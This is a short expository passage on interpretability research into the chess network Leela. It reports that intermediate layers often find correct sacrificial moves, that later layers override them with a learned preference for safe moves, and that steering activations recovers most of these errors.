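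A network that looks ahead correctly may not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, stopping at an intermediate layer would have given the right move, but the final output was a different one. Such failures were not rare, since the same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the failures and found the usual signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

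In 87% of these failures, the correct line involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quieter move. The later layers increasingly favoured safe positions. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activity to counteract this preference, Leela found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. Safe moves are usually sensible, so the preference probably helped in most of the positions Leela trained on. But the search results it was learning to imitate would have put almost all their weight on the sacrifice. In these positions, Leela had apparently worked out the slower search's answer but failed to reproduce it.
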